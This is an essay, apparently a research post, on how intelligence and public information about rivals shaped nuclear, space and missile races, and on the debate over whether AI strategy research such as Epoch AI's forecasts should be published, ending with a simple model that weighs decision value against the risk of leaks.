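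This material included the design of the plutonium bomb, which came from two spies. The second source reassured Soviet scientists that the design was not a trick, and they tested a copy in August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimates that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. The historian Michael Gordin doubts that the stolen data saved them much time, because they had to check it so laboriously, but agrees that it spared them a lot of uncertainty. Assadi thinks the reduced uncertainty could have mattered too. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he expected Soviet nuclear weapons to deter the United States.

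The spies mostly passed on methods, so the case is better evidence about technical than about strategic information. Ted Hall, a young physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, later claimed that he had at first meant to reveal only that the American project existed. Assadi doubts this, because in 1944 Hall had said that the Soviet Union should also keep up with the experiments and construction.

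Some of the evidence does concern strategic information, and it is mixed. Holloway found that Soviet leaders paid too little attention to wartime intelligence about the American programme, so they moved more slowly than it justified. But when the United States published an official history of the programme five days after bombing Hiroshima, Soviet engineers used it as a general guide. Groves had allowed the publication because he thought only the technical details needed protecting. His critics replied that even an outline of what had worked would save a rival time, and Gordin thinks they were more right than wrong.

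Assadi applies Armstrong and colleagues' race model to AI and concludes that espionage probably makes disaster more likely, because spies tell competitors about each other, reduce the leader's lead and increase enmity. People who care about safety might therefore want to prevent spying even if they don't mind which developer wins. A commenter objected that a lead makes a developer more careful only if the developer knows it is ahead. Without information about its rivals, it would have to assume they were at least as advanced, and would spend as little on safety as it could justify. Groves reasoned similarly when he refused to rule out a German bomb.

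One reply distinguished secret techniques from secret achievements. If developers hid their methods but everyone knew roughly how capable their systems were, a leader could be sure of its lead without spying. The commenter's side then asked how anyone could get developers to disclose their capabilities honestly and credibly. This is a serious difficulty. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union hid its missile technology but boasted about its achievements, and many of the boasts were false.

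### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and the news was true and public. Each side already knew that the other had a satellite programme, but the United States had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. After the launch, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he gave new priority to the delayed American project. A test failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958.

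Eisenhower had never thought of the satellite programme as a race. According to The Space Review, he saw the launch of Sputnik as a Soviet blunder but couldn't say why publicly, because the idea of spy satellites was still one of America's biggest secrets. Newspapers, scientists and members of Congress were much more alarmed. He eventually agreed to spend more on defence than he thought necessary, though less than many of them wanted. News of a rival's success can therefore speed up a programme even when the person in charge isn't worried.

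The effects lasted for years. From 1964 to 1966 the United States spent more than 4% of its federal budget on NASA. Lyndon Johnson had introduced the law that set up the civilian space programme as a senator in 1958. Nine years later, as president, he boasted that the thrust of American rocket engines had increased 50-fold.

Sputnik also made American estimates of Soviet missiles less accurate. At the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian John Prados noted that in early 1957 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have one or a few intercontinental missiles ready to fire in 1961. This was close to the truth. Then, within weeks, the Soviet Union announced a successful missile test and launched two satellites. According to a history released by the CIA (1975), these events prompted a new estimate, which suggested that the Soviet missile programme might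 be on a "crash" basis and started the missile gap controversy. The launches showed that Soviet rockets worked, but many Americans also took them as evidence that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of missiles.

### The missile gap

American analysts came to expect about 200 Soviet intercontinental missiles by 1961, enough to raise fears of a surprise attack that would destroy most of America's nuclear forces. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Soviet Union had four in 1961. The historian Tim Naftali told a JFK Library audience that Khrushchev was bluffing because he knew he was behind and feared that the Americans would take advantage. A spy in the Pentagon gave Khrushchev access to American intelligence estimates.

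The alarming estimates spread more easily than the evidence against them. The Air Force, which would get more missiles if the Soviet threat looked larger, leaked its high figures to the press. In an interview kept by the National Security Archive, Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defence in 1961, recalled that one Air Force report reached Senator Stuart Symington, who passed it to John F. Kennedy. Kennedy believed it and used it in his presidential campaign. Eisenhower denied there was a missile gap, but couldn't reveal the spy plane that supplied some of his evidence.

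Even a refusal to share information could add to the alarm. In early 1960 Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, would not tell a Senate committee what was in the latest estimate. By Prados's account, Symington instead asked him to divide 36 by 12. The next day's *New York Times* reported that Dulles had conceded a three-to-one Soviet advantage.

Better photographs from planes and satellites gradually exposed the error. McNamara recalled learning within about three weeks of taking office that the Air Force report was wrong, and according to the journalist Fred Kaplan, most senior officials understood by March 1961 that there was no gap in the Soviet Union's favour. An official estimate that September, published in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961), contained a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers. Air Force intelligence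 still put the number at about 50, partly because it thought Soviet foreign policy was too aggressive for a country with few missiles. It had mistaken Khrushchev's bluff for real strength.

Later forecasts were not consistently too high, as this comparison shows:

| Date | American forecast of Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | About 200 | 4 |
| Mid-1963 | 75–125 (Air Force: about 250) | 105–120 in October 1963 |
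| Fiscal year 1968 | 514–582 | 600–700 (revised forecast) |

The October 1963 figure is from another estimate published by the State Department, and the revised forecast is from McNamara's *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. After badly exaggerating the Soviet force, American officials underestimated how fast it would grow. The strategist Wohlstetter (1974) compared 51 forecasts by American defence secretaries with what the Soviet Union eventually deployed, and in 49 cases it deployed more than the middle of the forecast range.

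### What the correction changed

When the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had about 40 intercontinental missiles. By 1965 it had more than 1,000, so it built almost all of them after learning that it was ahead. Kennedy asked McNamara why the country still needed so many. According to Naftali, the answer was political: nobody wanted to risk the Soviet Union starting a major programme and overtaking the United States in four years. By 1967 the country also had 656 launchers on submarines, and in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech that year McNamara defended planning for the "worst plausible case". A planner who follows this rule responds to what a rival might be able to build, so even accurate news about what the rival has already built may not slow the planner's own programme.

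The correction did affect other policies. Naftali describes how the Kennedy administration became less worried about a Soviet first strike and more worried about Soviet influence in poorer countries, so it put more effort into fighting insurgencies. The administration also had to decide how to tell Khrushchev that it knew he was bluffing. Kennedy and his brother had a private channel to him, but nobody seems to have suggested using it. Instead, the deputy secretary of defence said in a public speech that the United States was ahead.

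Soviet records show Khrushchev telling his colleagues that the Americans would now try to extract concessions through strength, as he had done. He decided to put pressure on the United States around the world in 1962, and Naftali believes that this led to the Cuban missile crisis. Other motives, such as protecting Cuba, may also have mattered. But if Naftali is right, a true and public announcement of a large lead helped cause one of the most dangerous episodes of the Cold War.

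The announcement is harder to blame for the growth of the Soviet missile force. In October 1963, American intelligence knew of 18 Soviet missile complexes. The Soviet Union had begun all of them before December 1961, so most of the planning must have come before the announcement. The American build-up may have encouraged later Soviet growth, but Fred Kaplan noted that others think this growth would have happened anyway.

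The missile gap might not have arisen without the estimates, but they were not its only cause. A paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the estimates contributed to the crisis but that the Soviet surge in missile tests and space flight caused it. The CIA had an interest in defending the estimates because it had helped write them, but the change in its forecast after the summer of 1957 supports part of the paper's argument.

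### Do the cases fit the race model?

Emery-Xu and colleagues use history to illustrate their model of how information affects a race. They classify four cases by the size of the gap between the competitors and by whether capabilities were public, and rate how much risk the laggard took:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear weapons | High risk: intercontinental missiles |
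| Public information | High risk: the space race | Low risk: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The missile case fits the model poorly. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might not have raced if the Soviet leadership had backed up its claims, but the claims were false, so the leadership couldn't have done so. Honest disclosure would have shown that the United States was ahead, and the Americans built most of their missiles after learning this themselves. The model also concerns races to develop a new technology, whereas much of this competition involved building more of an existing one. After the deputy secretary's speech, the gap was both large and public, a combination that the table associates with low risk.

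The space race is a better example of public news leading to faster work. The table rates it as high-risk, but there is little evidence that it was. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge in a note that it was probably less risky overall than many other technology races. They mention the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, but that happened in 1986, long after the race to the Moon ended.

In their account, South Africa worked in secret from 1971, assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. No race followed because its rivals didn't know how far behind they were. They describe the first weapon as a thermonuclear (hydrogen) bomb, which is doubtful, since the United States needed seven years to get from its first atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union needed four.

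South Africa's place in the table is also hard to justify. The gap was large if its rivals were neighbours without nuclear weapons, and enormous if they were the two superpowers. The programme wasn't entirely private either, since the United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa. Secrecy may have helped prevent a race, but the neighbours might also have lacked the money, the skills or the desire to build a bomb.

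Most countries in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty know that they are far behind the nuclear powers and don't try to catch up. But the treaty also gives them access to civilian nuclear technology, and they risk retaliation if they build weapons, so their restraint doesn't show what effect knowing about a large gap would have on its own. North Korea knew about the gap and built weapons anyway, which Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute to high enmity.

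### How similar is AI?

The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that officials and experts regularly compare the arrival of superintelligence to the birth of nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the comparison to argue that states need a strategy for AI, as they once did for nuclear weapons. But participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) stressed that states developed and tightly controlled nuclear technology, whereas private companies and commercial uses drive most AI research.

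Commercial demand makes reassuring news less likely to slow AI development. The Manhattan Project needed new purposes to continue after the German threat disappeared, but an AI company has a reason to continue even if its closest rival fails, because customers will pay for better models. Alarming news can still make the company speed up. A chief executive who isn't worried by a competitor's breakthrough may face pressure from investors, much as Eisenhower did from Congress.

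AI companies also show more of their progress than the missile programmes did. Rivals can test released models, so they would soon notice if a developer exaggerated what its products could do, as Khrushchev exaggerated his missile programme. Unreleased models are much harder to judge. Satellites can photograph data centres and missile sites, but a photograph of a data centre doesn't show what its software can do. If companies stop releasing their best models, as Patel expects, their rivals will rely more on rumours and boasts.

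Secrets may also leak more easily from companies. Assadi points out that employees who steal commercial secrets face lighter penalties than people who spy on a state's weapons programme, so money is more likely to tempt them. If governments took over AI projects, the penalties would rise, but nationalism could become a stronger motive for spying. How much a rival would gain from stolen secrets depends on what is holding it back. Ideas about algorithms, for example, would help less if progress came mainly from using more computing power.

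AI developers can also respond much faster. According to the September 1961 estimate, the Soviet Union needed about two years to build even its simpler missile complexes, so the United States had time to discover them before they were finished. OpenAI responded within days to the Navier–Stokes rumour, which was partly wrong. A company with spare computing power could act on a false report before anyone could correct it.

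## Should research on AI strategy be published?

A research group that publishes an accurate estimate of a developer's progress may correct a false rumour before a rival acts on it. But the estimate may also give the rival a better reason to hurry than the rumour did. People who study AI strategy have disagreed for about a decade over how much of their work to publish. One institute, Epoch AI, publishes almost everything, and its history illustrates some of the possible consequences.

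### Different kinds of openness

In 2017 Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argued that a developer can be open in some ways and closed in others, and that the effects differ. He reached a separate judgement on each kind of openness:

| What the developer reveals | Judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety techniques and known risks | Good, if it reveals little else | Outsiders can find mistakes and help |
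| Values, goals and governance | Generally good | Competitors have less reason to fear one another |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Science and source code | Good in the near term, risky late in a race | Rivals catch up, so the leader can't afford to slow down |

His main worry is that openness could bring competitors closer together at the end of the race. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front. Suppose a developer has a working system and needs six more months to build and test the controls for it. With a one-year lead, it can do this work and still be first, but with a one-month lead, it would have to give up first place, perhaps to someone less careful. In a close race, a developer could also lose its lead by using a safety method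 that slows the system down.

The number of developers near the front also matters, because it takes only one to go ahead without safeguards. If each has an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does rises from 27% with three developers to 65% with ten.

This argument applies mostly to technical information, because revealing how capable a developer's systems are doesn't shorten its lead. Bostrom notes that openness about capabilities can still make a race worse in some models. Later models differ on when this happens, so "mixed" still looks like the right judgement.

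Openness about capabilities also has benefits that don't depend on technical details. Governments and other organisations can plan better if they know what AI can do and what to expect next. Accurate forecasts could direct more money to safety when the danger is greatest. A government could see when it would have to step in to take control of a leading project. Bostrom is unsure whether that would be good, since it depends on who would otherwise control the technology.

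Openness about goals helps projects whose aims many people share. It can also lower enmity, in the race models' sense, because a competitor that expects to gain from a rival's success has less reason to skimp on safety to beat it. Developers could make their stated goals more credible by owning shares in one another or running joint research projects.

Openness about safety is useful partly because outsiders can catch developers' mistakes. Bostrom thinks that developers can more easily fool themselves about a system's safety than about its abilities, because they get less objective feedback on safety, so outside critics have more to add there. The same reasoning applies to strategy research, where a bad forecast can go undetected for years.

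The harm from openness depends partly on timing. Technical ideas released long before the final stage of a race will probably have spread by then anyway, so a project could publish openly at first and stop later. But if it keeps that option, rivals can't treat its openness as a promise to share the benefits. Based on their model, Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly think capabilities are safer to reveal early in a race than late.

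People also disagree about who should be informed. Some would inform only experts and officials, because they think a wide public debate would be more heated than informative, as they believe happened with genetically modified crops in Europe. Others think the subject is too important to leave to programmers, chief executives and government insiders. Bostrom describes both views without choosing between them.

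All of this concerns developers that reveal facts about themselves. But a research group that publishes facts about a developer can't make promises on the developer's behalf, so exposing a plan may cause suspicion where a voluntary statement would have built trust. In 2017 the leading companies also regularly presented their latest work at conferences. Now they keep their strongest models private for a time, so rivals can learn much more from an outside estimate.

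### A dispute over public strategy research

In 2019 three researchers published an essay calling for more research into strategies for reducing existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. They thought the field knew its goal but not how to reach it, so it was more useful to learn which broad plans would help than to refine any one of them. They encouraged researchers to publish their private ideas online, even in rough form, unless the ideas were hazardous.

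Wei Dai, a computer engineer interested in AI strategy, replied that he had recently heard that people at places such as OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were sharing a fair amount of work in private documents. He could try to join these discussions, press for them to become public, or help start a separate public one. Setting aside hazards and funding, he preferred the last option, because groups that work in different ways have different blind spots. He pointed out that Bitcoin had come from an informal online forum, not from a university or a company.

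Another participant thought that public strategy research would probably do more harm than good, because good work would run into information hazards and bad work would confuse people. In their view, prudent funders would therefore not want to pay for a parallel public discussion.

But work can contain some hazardous information and still do more good than harm. One of the essay's authors gave two examples of public work that seemed to have done so. The first was Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, which describes advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single agent. The second was the paper on the unilateralist's curse, the problem that when anyone can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

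The objector answered that Drexler's work had not come from public discussion, and that a private process could still have good public results. The objector also held that a public process could not avoid hazards, presumably because nobody can check an idea before everyone else reads it. This made the disagreement much smaller, since both sides accepted that some finished research should be public and differed over who should see research before it was finished.

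The worry about confusion applies to private work as well. A funder who relies on a flawed confidential forecast could misallocate millions, and fewer people would have had a chance to spot the flaw. The essay favored open discussion partly because a wider range of critics would, on average, improve the ideas. Openness would also let outsiders learn enough to contribute, including those without connections at the big institutes. Researchers already had a network for privately sharing drafts of hazardous material. The essay's author admitted to a limited understanding of information hazards and thought that learning more might drastically change the conclusion.

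Kristoffersson, another of the three, argued that if people could discuss *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book about the dangers of advanced AI, they could also discuss the non-hazardous parts of strategy. He thought even ten active people could keep a lively discussion going.

The silence may have had less to do with hazards than with habit and incentives, which one of the essay's authors guessed explained much of it. Researchers at a large institute could get quick feedback from colleagues, so they had little to gain from posting their drafts for strangers. If so, the experts' silence is only weak evidence that they had judged their work too dangerous to publish.

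The essay also argued that strategy research is less likely to do harm directly because its recommendations are general and a long way from being put into practice, which leaves time to correct mistakes. This argument supports publishing advice more than it supports publishing facts. A recommendation to work more closely with regulators has no effect until many people act on it, but a company can respond at once to the news that it has fallen behind.

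### What secrecy does to mistakes and trust

A second dispute that year began with an essay accusing parts of the AI field of exaggerating how soon advanced AI would arrive. It also criticised people who used the danger as a reason to discuss strategy only in private.

A participant who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, defended some secrecy in a personal capacity. Suppose a researcher expects AI soon because two existing techniques might work well together. If the researcher publishes this reason, somebody may combine them. The participant thought that openly discussing whether nuclear weapons were possible would have carried similar risks. But if somebody has already tried the combination and found that it fails, a researcher who keeps the idea secret is less likely to find out. Private conversations with well-informed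 people offer some chance of learning this, though a smaller one than publication.

Someone else suggested a compromise. Forecasters could publish the probability they give to each date, and roughly how much of the forecast depends on general evidence, such as past rates of progress, and how much on technical ideas they won't share. Saying nothing has several costs:

- Forecasts that nobody has checked are more likely to be wrong, so safety researchers may choose the wrong projects.
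- People waste time working out the same arguments separately and guessing whom to trust.
- It is harder to coordinate, because people don't know what the others know.
- Outsiders, including other AI researchers, take the field less seriously.

The same person argued that AI is so hard to predict that a secret insight is probably wrong, in which case revealing it would do little harm. This is reasonable for technical ideas, since a method that doesn't work is no use to a rival, but strategic information can do harm even when it is wrong. The United States responded to a missile gap that didn't exist, and a company could respond to a mistaken forecast in the same way. The compromise also keeps only the technical reasons secret, and the date alone may make a rival hurry.

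Another participant went further and argued that strategy should be public even when technical details should not. Anyone who would prefer informed readers to have worse beliefs about AI strategy gives the public reason for distrust. Much of the danger comes from people who act on bad beliefs, or who are frightened because they don't know what others are planning. More openness should help with both. Countries often spy on each other because they don't know what their rivals are planning, and finding out can prevent an unnecessary arms race.

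An opponent replied that one could say the same about almost any subject, so the argument doesn't show whether a particular topic is hazardous. Suppose Alice has found a real hazard but can't explain the hazard without spreading it. If everyone treats her silence as a sign of bad faith, they punish her for being careful. She may then reveal too much or avoid the research.

One suggestion is that Alice could explain the hazard to Carol, whom both Alice and her critic Bob trust, and Carol could tell Bob how serious it is. METR plays a similar role when it reads Anthropic's confidential evidence and publishes its own conclusion. The arrangement gives Bob some assurance without telling him the secret, but it depends on both sides trusting the same person. Otherwise, they will argue about that person's judgement instead.

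Secrecy can also fail because rivals can infer the reasons for a plan from the plan itself. One participant gave the example of the American space shuttle, which the government justified as a way to save money, although the figures didn't support this. On this account, Soviet planners assumed that the Americans had a secret use for the shuttle and built a copy to be ready. The participant argued that if there had been a secret use, the Soviets might have found it by asking what the Americans knew. But there was none, so an honest and believable explanation might have saved the Soviet Union the cost of building a shuttle. The example also shows that a rival may race because it doesn't understand what the other side is doing.

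### Epoch AI's choice to publish

Epoch AI began as a group of volunteers who started collecting data on AI models in 2021, according to its *Making sense of AI*. When they formally set up the organisation in 2022, they wanted to clarify when and how transformative AI would arrive, so that funders, policymakers and technical researchers could make better decisions. They had already measured the computing power behind more than 100 AI models and released the data. *The Economist* and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, featured this work.

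One reader of the launch announcement worried about the publicity. The reader thought forecasts could be extremely beneficial, but that getting more people excited about scaling (improving AI by training larger models with more computing power) could do harm. *The Economist* had presented Epoch's work under the title "The blessings of scale". How did Epoch decide what to study and how to communicate it?

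As one precaution, Epoch's staff told their colleagues before publishing anything, so that they could object. This led to three in-depth conversations, none of which substantially changed the result. Epoch exercised most of its caution earlier. In at least three other cases, it dropped a project or removed information from an article because of concerns such as drawing attention to a topic. Outsiders can't judge those decisions, because explaining them fully would draw the same attention.

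Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, accepted that the organisation was responsible for any harm its work might do, but thought AI safety researchers had become too secretive. In his view, major companies already had huge incentives to invest in AI, so discussing scaling was unlikely to make them invest much more, but people who cared about safety would benefit from the best guesses of those who had studied the subject most.

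This is a good argument about the largest developers, which knew more about their own results than Epoch did. It is less convincing about smaller companies, investors and governments, which knew less in 2022 and could have learned something new from Epoch's charts even if OpenAI and Google learned nothing. Some of them could also provide money or computing power that the developers needed.

By 2025 the criticism had become sharper. One critic thought that Epoch was showing investors and policymakers how valuable AI could be and which bottlenecks to work around, and was building tests that developers could aim to pass. The critic also complained that Epoch rarely mentioned the risks. Sevilla replied that he took the risks seriously but had become more sceptical of them over the previous two years. Epoch's managers had chosen not to discuss risk publicly, partly because they disagreed with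 each other and partly because it would alienate some of the people they wanted to reach. They also thought the evidence on risk was too weak to write about.

In the same reply he accepted that some of Epoch's work had plausibly sped up AI development, citing FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI, and a paper on training AI models across several sites. His defence had changed since 2022, when he expected Epoch's work to add little to the incentives companies already had. He now thought that some of it might well speed up AI development, and that this was acceptable in return for better evidence and better decisions.

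FrontierMath, a test of how well AI models can do mathematics, also shows that an institute committed to openness can still give one competitor an advantage. The public learned the models' results, but according to Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), OpenAI commissioned the problems and was the only AI company with access to them. Epoch had told contributors about OpenAI's funding only if they asked, which it later called a mistake. It promised to tell all contributors in future, to keep ownership of new tests and to offer companies equal access.

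Some of Epoch's other work is private too. It has advised Google, government agencies and investment firms, and it sometimes gives clients confidential reports on what its findings mean for them. It usually publishes the underlying research, except on subjects such as sensitive government work. It has hesitated to test unreleased models for developers, because a confidentiality agreement might prevent it from sharing what it learned.

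Epoch AI takes no position on whether faster AI progress would be good for society, and its staff disagree about it. It will continue with projects that speed up or slow down AI if their main purpose is to improve public understanding. Its current policy is to publish all its research by default. This makes its behaviour predictable, but judging projects mainly by their purpose gives little weight to their side effects.

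### A public record of data centres

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) is probably the clearest example of strategic information that anyone can use. It covers construction timelines for major AI data centres, which Epoch works out from satellite images, permits and public documents. Anyone can download and reuse the data if they credit Epoch.

Collecting these clues in one place creates an attention hazard, but a large developer has the resources to find them itself. Most legislators, journalists and small institutes don't, so they probably gain more from the collection. Epoch AI similarly argues that without its data work, most information about AI would stay with a few people close to the technology, and everyone else would have a limited and delayed view.

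Data centres also take a long time to build. OpenAI could respond within days to a rumour about mathematics because it already had the computing power, but a company that sees a rival's new site can't match it in a week. This gives regulators more time to act. If developers agreed to limit their computing power, they would need a way to check one another's sites, and a public database would make cheating harder. Without an agreement, a government could conclude from the same data that its companies were falling behind and needed subsidies.

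### The Mechanize dispute

In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch to found Mechanize, a company that would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to help AI learn people's jobs. It aimed for the full automation of the economy. (Epoch AI counts one more departing employee, giving Besiroglu and three others.)

Many people concerned about AI safety were angry. Epoch had received money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the investor Jaan Tallinn, who had both supported work on AI risk. Critics felt that safety funding had helped train people who were now trying to speed up AI. They also thought the founders had damaged trust. Forecasting institutes benefit from hiring people with different opinions, and outsiders need to be able to share information with them freely. Both are harder if an employee might use what they learn to start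 an AI company.

Defenders replied that Epoch had never been a safety organisation in the usual sense and that its founders had been open about their views. Barnett argued that faster progress would improve the health and wealth of people living now, and he saw no predictable long-term harm that would outweigh this. Sevilla, who stayed at Epoch, also supported somewhat faster development. He wanted his parents and friends to live long enough to benefit from AI and would accept limited extra risk for this, but the position made him very nervous because his beliefs might change.

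Bostrom showed in 2017 how much depends on this choice of values. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who gives priority to people alive now has a strong reason to want powerful AI sooner. But someone who gives equal weight to future generations should care much more about whether it arrives safely than about when. Two people could therefore agree on how much a publication would speed up AI and still disagree about whether that is a reason not to publish it.

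The dispute over the money was partly about timing. In February 2023 Epoch was raising funds to cover its work until September 2025. One commenter suggested that if Epoch's views had changed after donors paid, it might have an ethical duty to return or redirect any unspent money. The same commenter acknowledged a good counterargument, that the donors paid for research and got it. Sevilla had reported that two senior people at Open Philanthropy particularly praised Epoch's paper on algorithmic progress because it directly informed their own models. Another commenter had seen no convincing evidence that Epoch or its founders had broken a specific commitment.

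Some critics wanted forecasting institutes to choose their staff more carefully. But one of Mechanize's founders thought that AGI was still 30 to 40 years away, and an institute that excluded people with such views could end up confirming what its staff already believed. One compromise would be to hire people with varied opinions who agree to limits on how they use what they learn. These limits would be hard to enforce after they leave, and the people most likely to accept them may be those who already worry about AI.

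The Mechanize case is weak evidence against publishing. The founders left with skills, reputations and contacts, which they could also have taken from a secretive institute. Such an institute might have lost more, because its staff would also have known things that nobody outside did. Most of the research was published, so Mechanize's competitors, critics and regulators could read it too.

### Did published forecasts change what people did?

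Sevilla noted that two outside forecasts, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, also relied heavily on Epoch's work, although he disagreed with their perspectives. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and that the United States should stay ahead of China. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a team led by Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, describes a race between American and Chinese developers. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone.

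In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario that warns about the dangers of an AI race. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He still gave a reason to race after reading the warning, but he probably didn't get that reason from the scenario. The United States had been restricting exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, so rivalry with China was already shaping its policy.

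Elmore considers *AI 2027* useful for outreach, even though she thinks most new timeline estimates don't change what campaigners should do. A confidential forecast can help a funder choose between two grants, but it can't persuade the public to support a pause. However, a forecast frightening enough to win public support will also reach companies and governments that may draw the opposite conclusion.

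*Situational Awareness* had a clearer effect on investors. Aschenbrenner set up an investment fund with the same name, which managed more than $1.5 billion by summer 2025, so some investors evidently found his view of the future convincing. However, a fund that buys existing shares gives the companies little new money directly, and the largest technology companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on data centres. Even if the essays attracted the whole $1.5 billion, they added very little to the total.

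The essays may have influenced government too. They predicted that the United States would eventually start a national AGI project and compared it to the Manhattan Project. Five months later, the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The resemblance is some evidence of influence, but a commission created to study competition with China could have reached the same idea by itself, especially since the Manhattan Project was an obvious comparison.

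An older example is more troubling for supporters of openness. In the 2019 dispute over secrecy, one participant thought that publishing early ideas about self-improving AI had clearly been right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had done much to spread these ideas and later became one of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that he thought Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

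Altman may have been teasing a prominent critic, and others would probably have founded such companies eventually. But he was in a position to know why OpenAI began, and his account fits the circumstances. Few investors took AGI seriously when DeepMind was looking for money in 2010, so a persuasive argument that it was possible and extremely important could make a large difference. By 2024 most large technology companies already believed this. Sevilla's argument that companies need no further encouragement is therefore much stronger today than it would have been when people first wrote about the subject.

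A forecast that has little effect on companies may also have little effect on anyone else, so a small effect on companies isn't enough reason to publish it. If another group would have released the same estimate three months later, publishing it now brings the harm and the benefit forward by only three months. The case for publication is strongest when developers already know something that regulators, funders and safety researchers don't. Most of Epoch's data on computing power and past progress probably meets this condition. A hidden lead at one company usually doesn't, because its rivals may know as little about it as the public does, and they can act on the news faster.

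## How can the benefit be weighed against the risk of spread?

A hidden lead at one company may be too dangerous to publish and still be worth knowing about. To decide, a research group can estimate four quantities separately and see which of them its choice depends on:

net value = decision value − (chance of a leak × chance that the leak matters × harm)

The decision value is the gain from having the information when choosing, as in the example of the funder with two programmes. A leak here means that competitors learn the information, and it matters only if they would not have learned it soon anyway. The harm is the damage that results if they learn it, measured in the same units as the decision value. If the investigation takes time or money, the group should subtract that too.

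### Three options

The group can leave the question alone, acquire the information and restrict it to a few holders, or acquire it and publish it. The numbers here are illustrative. The decision value is 1.2, which is what the 70% forecast was worth to the funder. A leak has a 25% chance of mattering and does harm of 20 if it does, so the expected harm per leak is 5. Each holder has a 2% chance of leaking, independently of the others, so the chance that at least one of n holders leaks is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

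| Option | Decision value | Chance that competitors learn it from the group | Expected harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not acquire | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Acquire, five holders | 1.2 | 9.6% | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Acquire, fifty holders | 1.2 | 64% | 3.2 | −2.0 |
| Acquire and publish | 1.2 | 100% | 5 | −3.8 |

The benefit outweighs the risk with up to 13 holders, but not with 14 or more. Publication does worst here partly because the table includes no extra benefit for it, although it would inform other people who could use the information. Publication would beat leaving the question alone if the total benefit rose above 5, and telling five people if it rose above 5.72. Because publication can't be undone, restricting the information first also has the advantage of leaving the option to publish later.

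Changing one input at a time shows how fragile the limit of 13 is:

| Change | Most holders before the harm exceeds the benefit |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| Each holder leaks with probability 1% | 27 |
| Each holder leaks with probability 5% | 5 |
| A leak matters half the time | 6 |
| Harm of 10 | 32 |
| Harm of 100 | 2 |
| Decision value of 0.3 | 3 |

In the last row, the funder can also choose the robust programme C, and even four holders would be too many. If the harm were below 4.8, any number of people could know, because the loss from even a certain leak would be less than 1.2. The harm is also the hardest input to estimate, and two sensible people could easily disagree about it by a factor of ten.

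### Who else should know?

A second funder or a regulator may also be able to use the information, so the benefit can grow with the number of people who have it. In the example, telling a sixth person adds about 0.09 to the expected harm. If that person is a funder with the same options and a tenth of the money, telling them adds about 0.12 to the benefit, so the group should do it. If the funder has only a twentieth of the money, the added benefit is 0.06, which is less than the added harm.

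Each additional holder adds less risk than the one before, because a leak becomes likely anyway. The 51st adds less than 0.04. If no holder has much money to allocate and each gains just 0.06, telling five people or fifty would lose about 0.18 either way, but telling a hundred would gain about 1.7. Information that is useful to a few powerful people should therefore stay with them. If it is slightly useful to many people, the group should probably either publish it or leave it alone, since sharing it with a few dozen brings most of the risk and little of the benefit.

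### How often do people leak?

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated leak rates from three scandals that insiders exposed: mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated; and flawed forensic work at the FBI. The rates ranged from about 4 in a million to 2.5 in 10,000 per person per year. Even at the highest rate, fifty people holding the information would have only about a 1.2% chance of a leak in a year, and the expected harm in the example would fall from 3.2 to 0.06.

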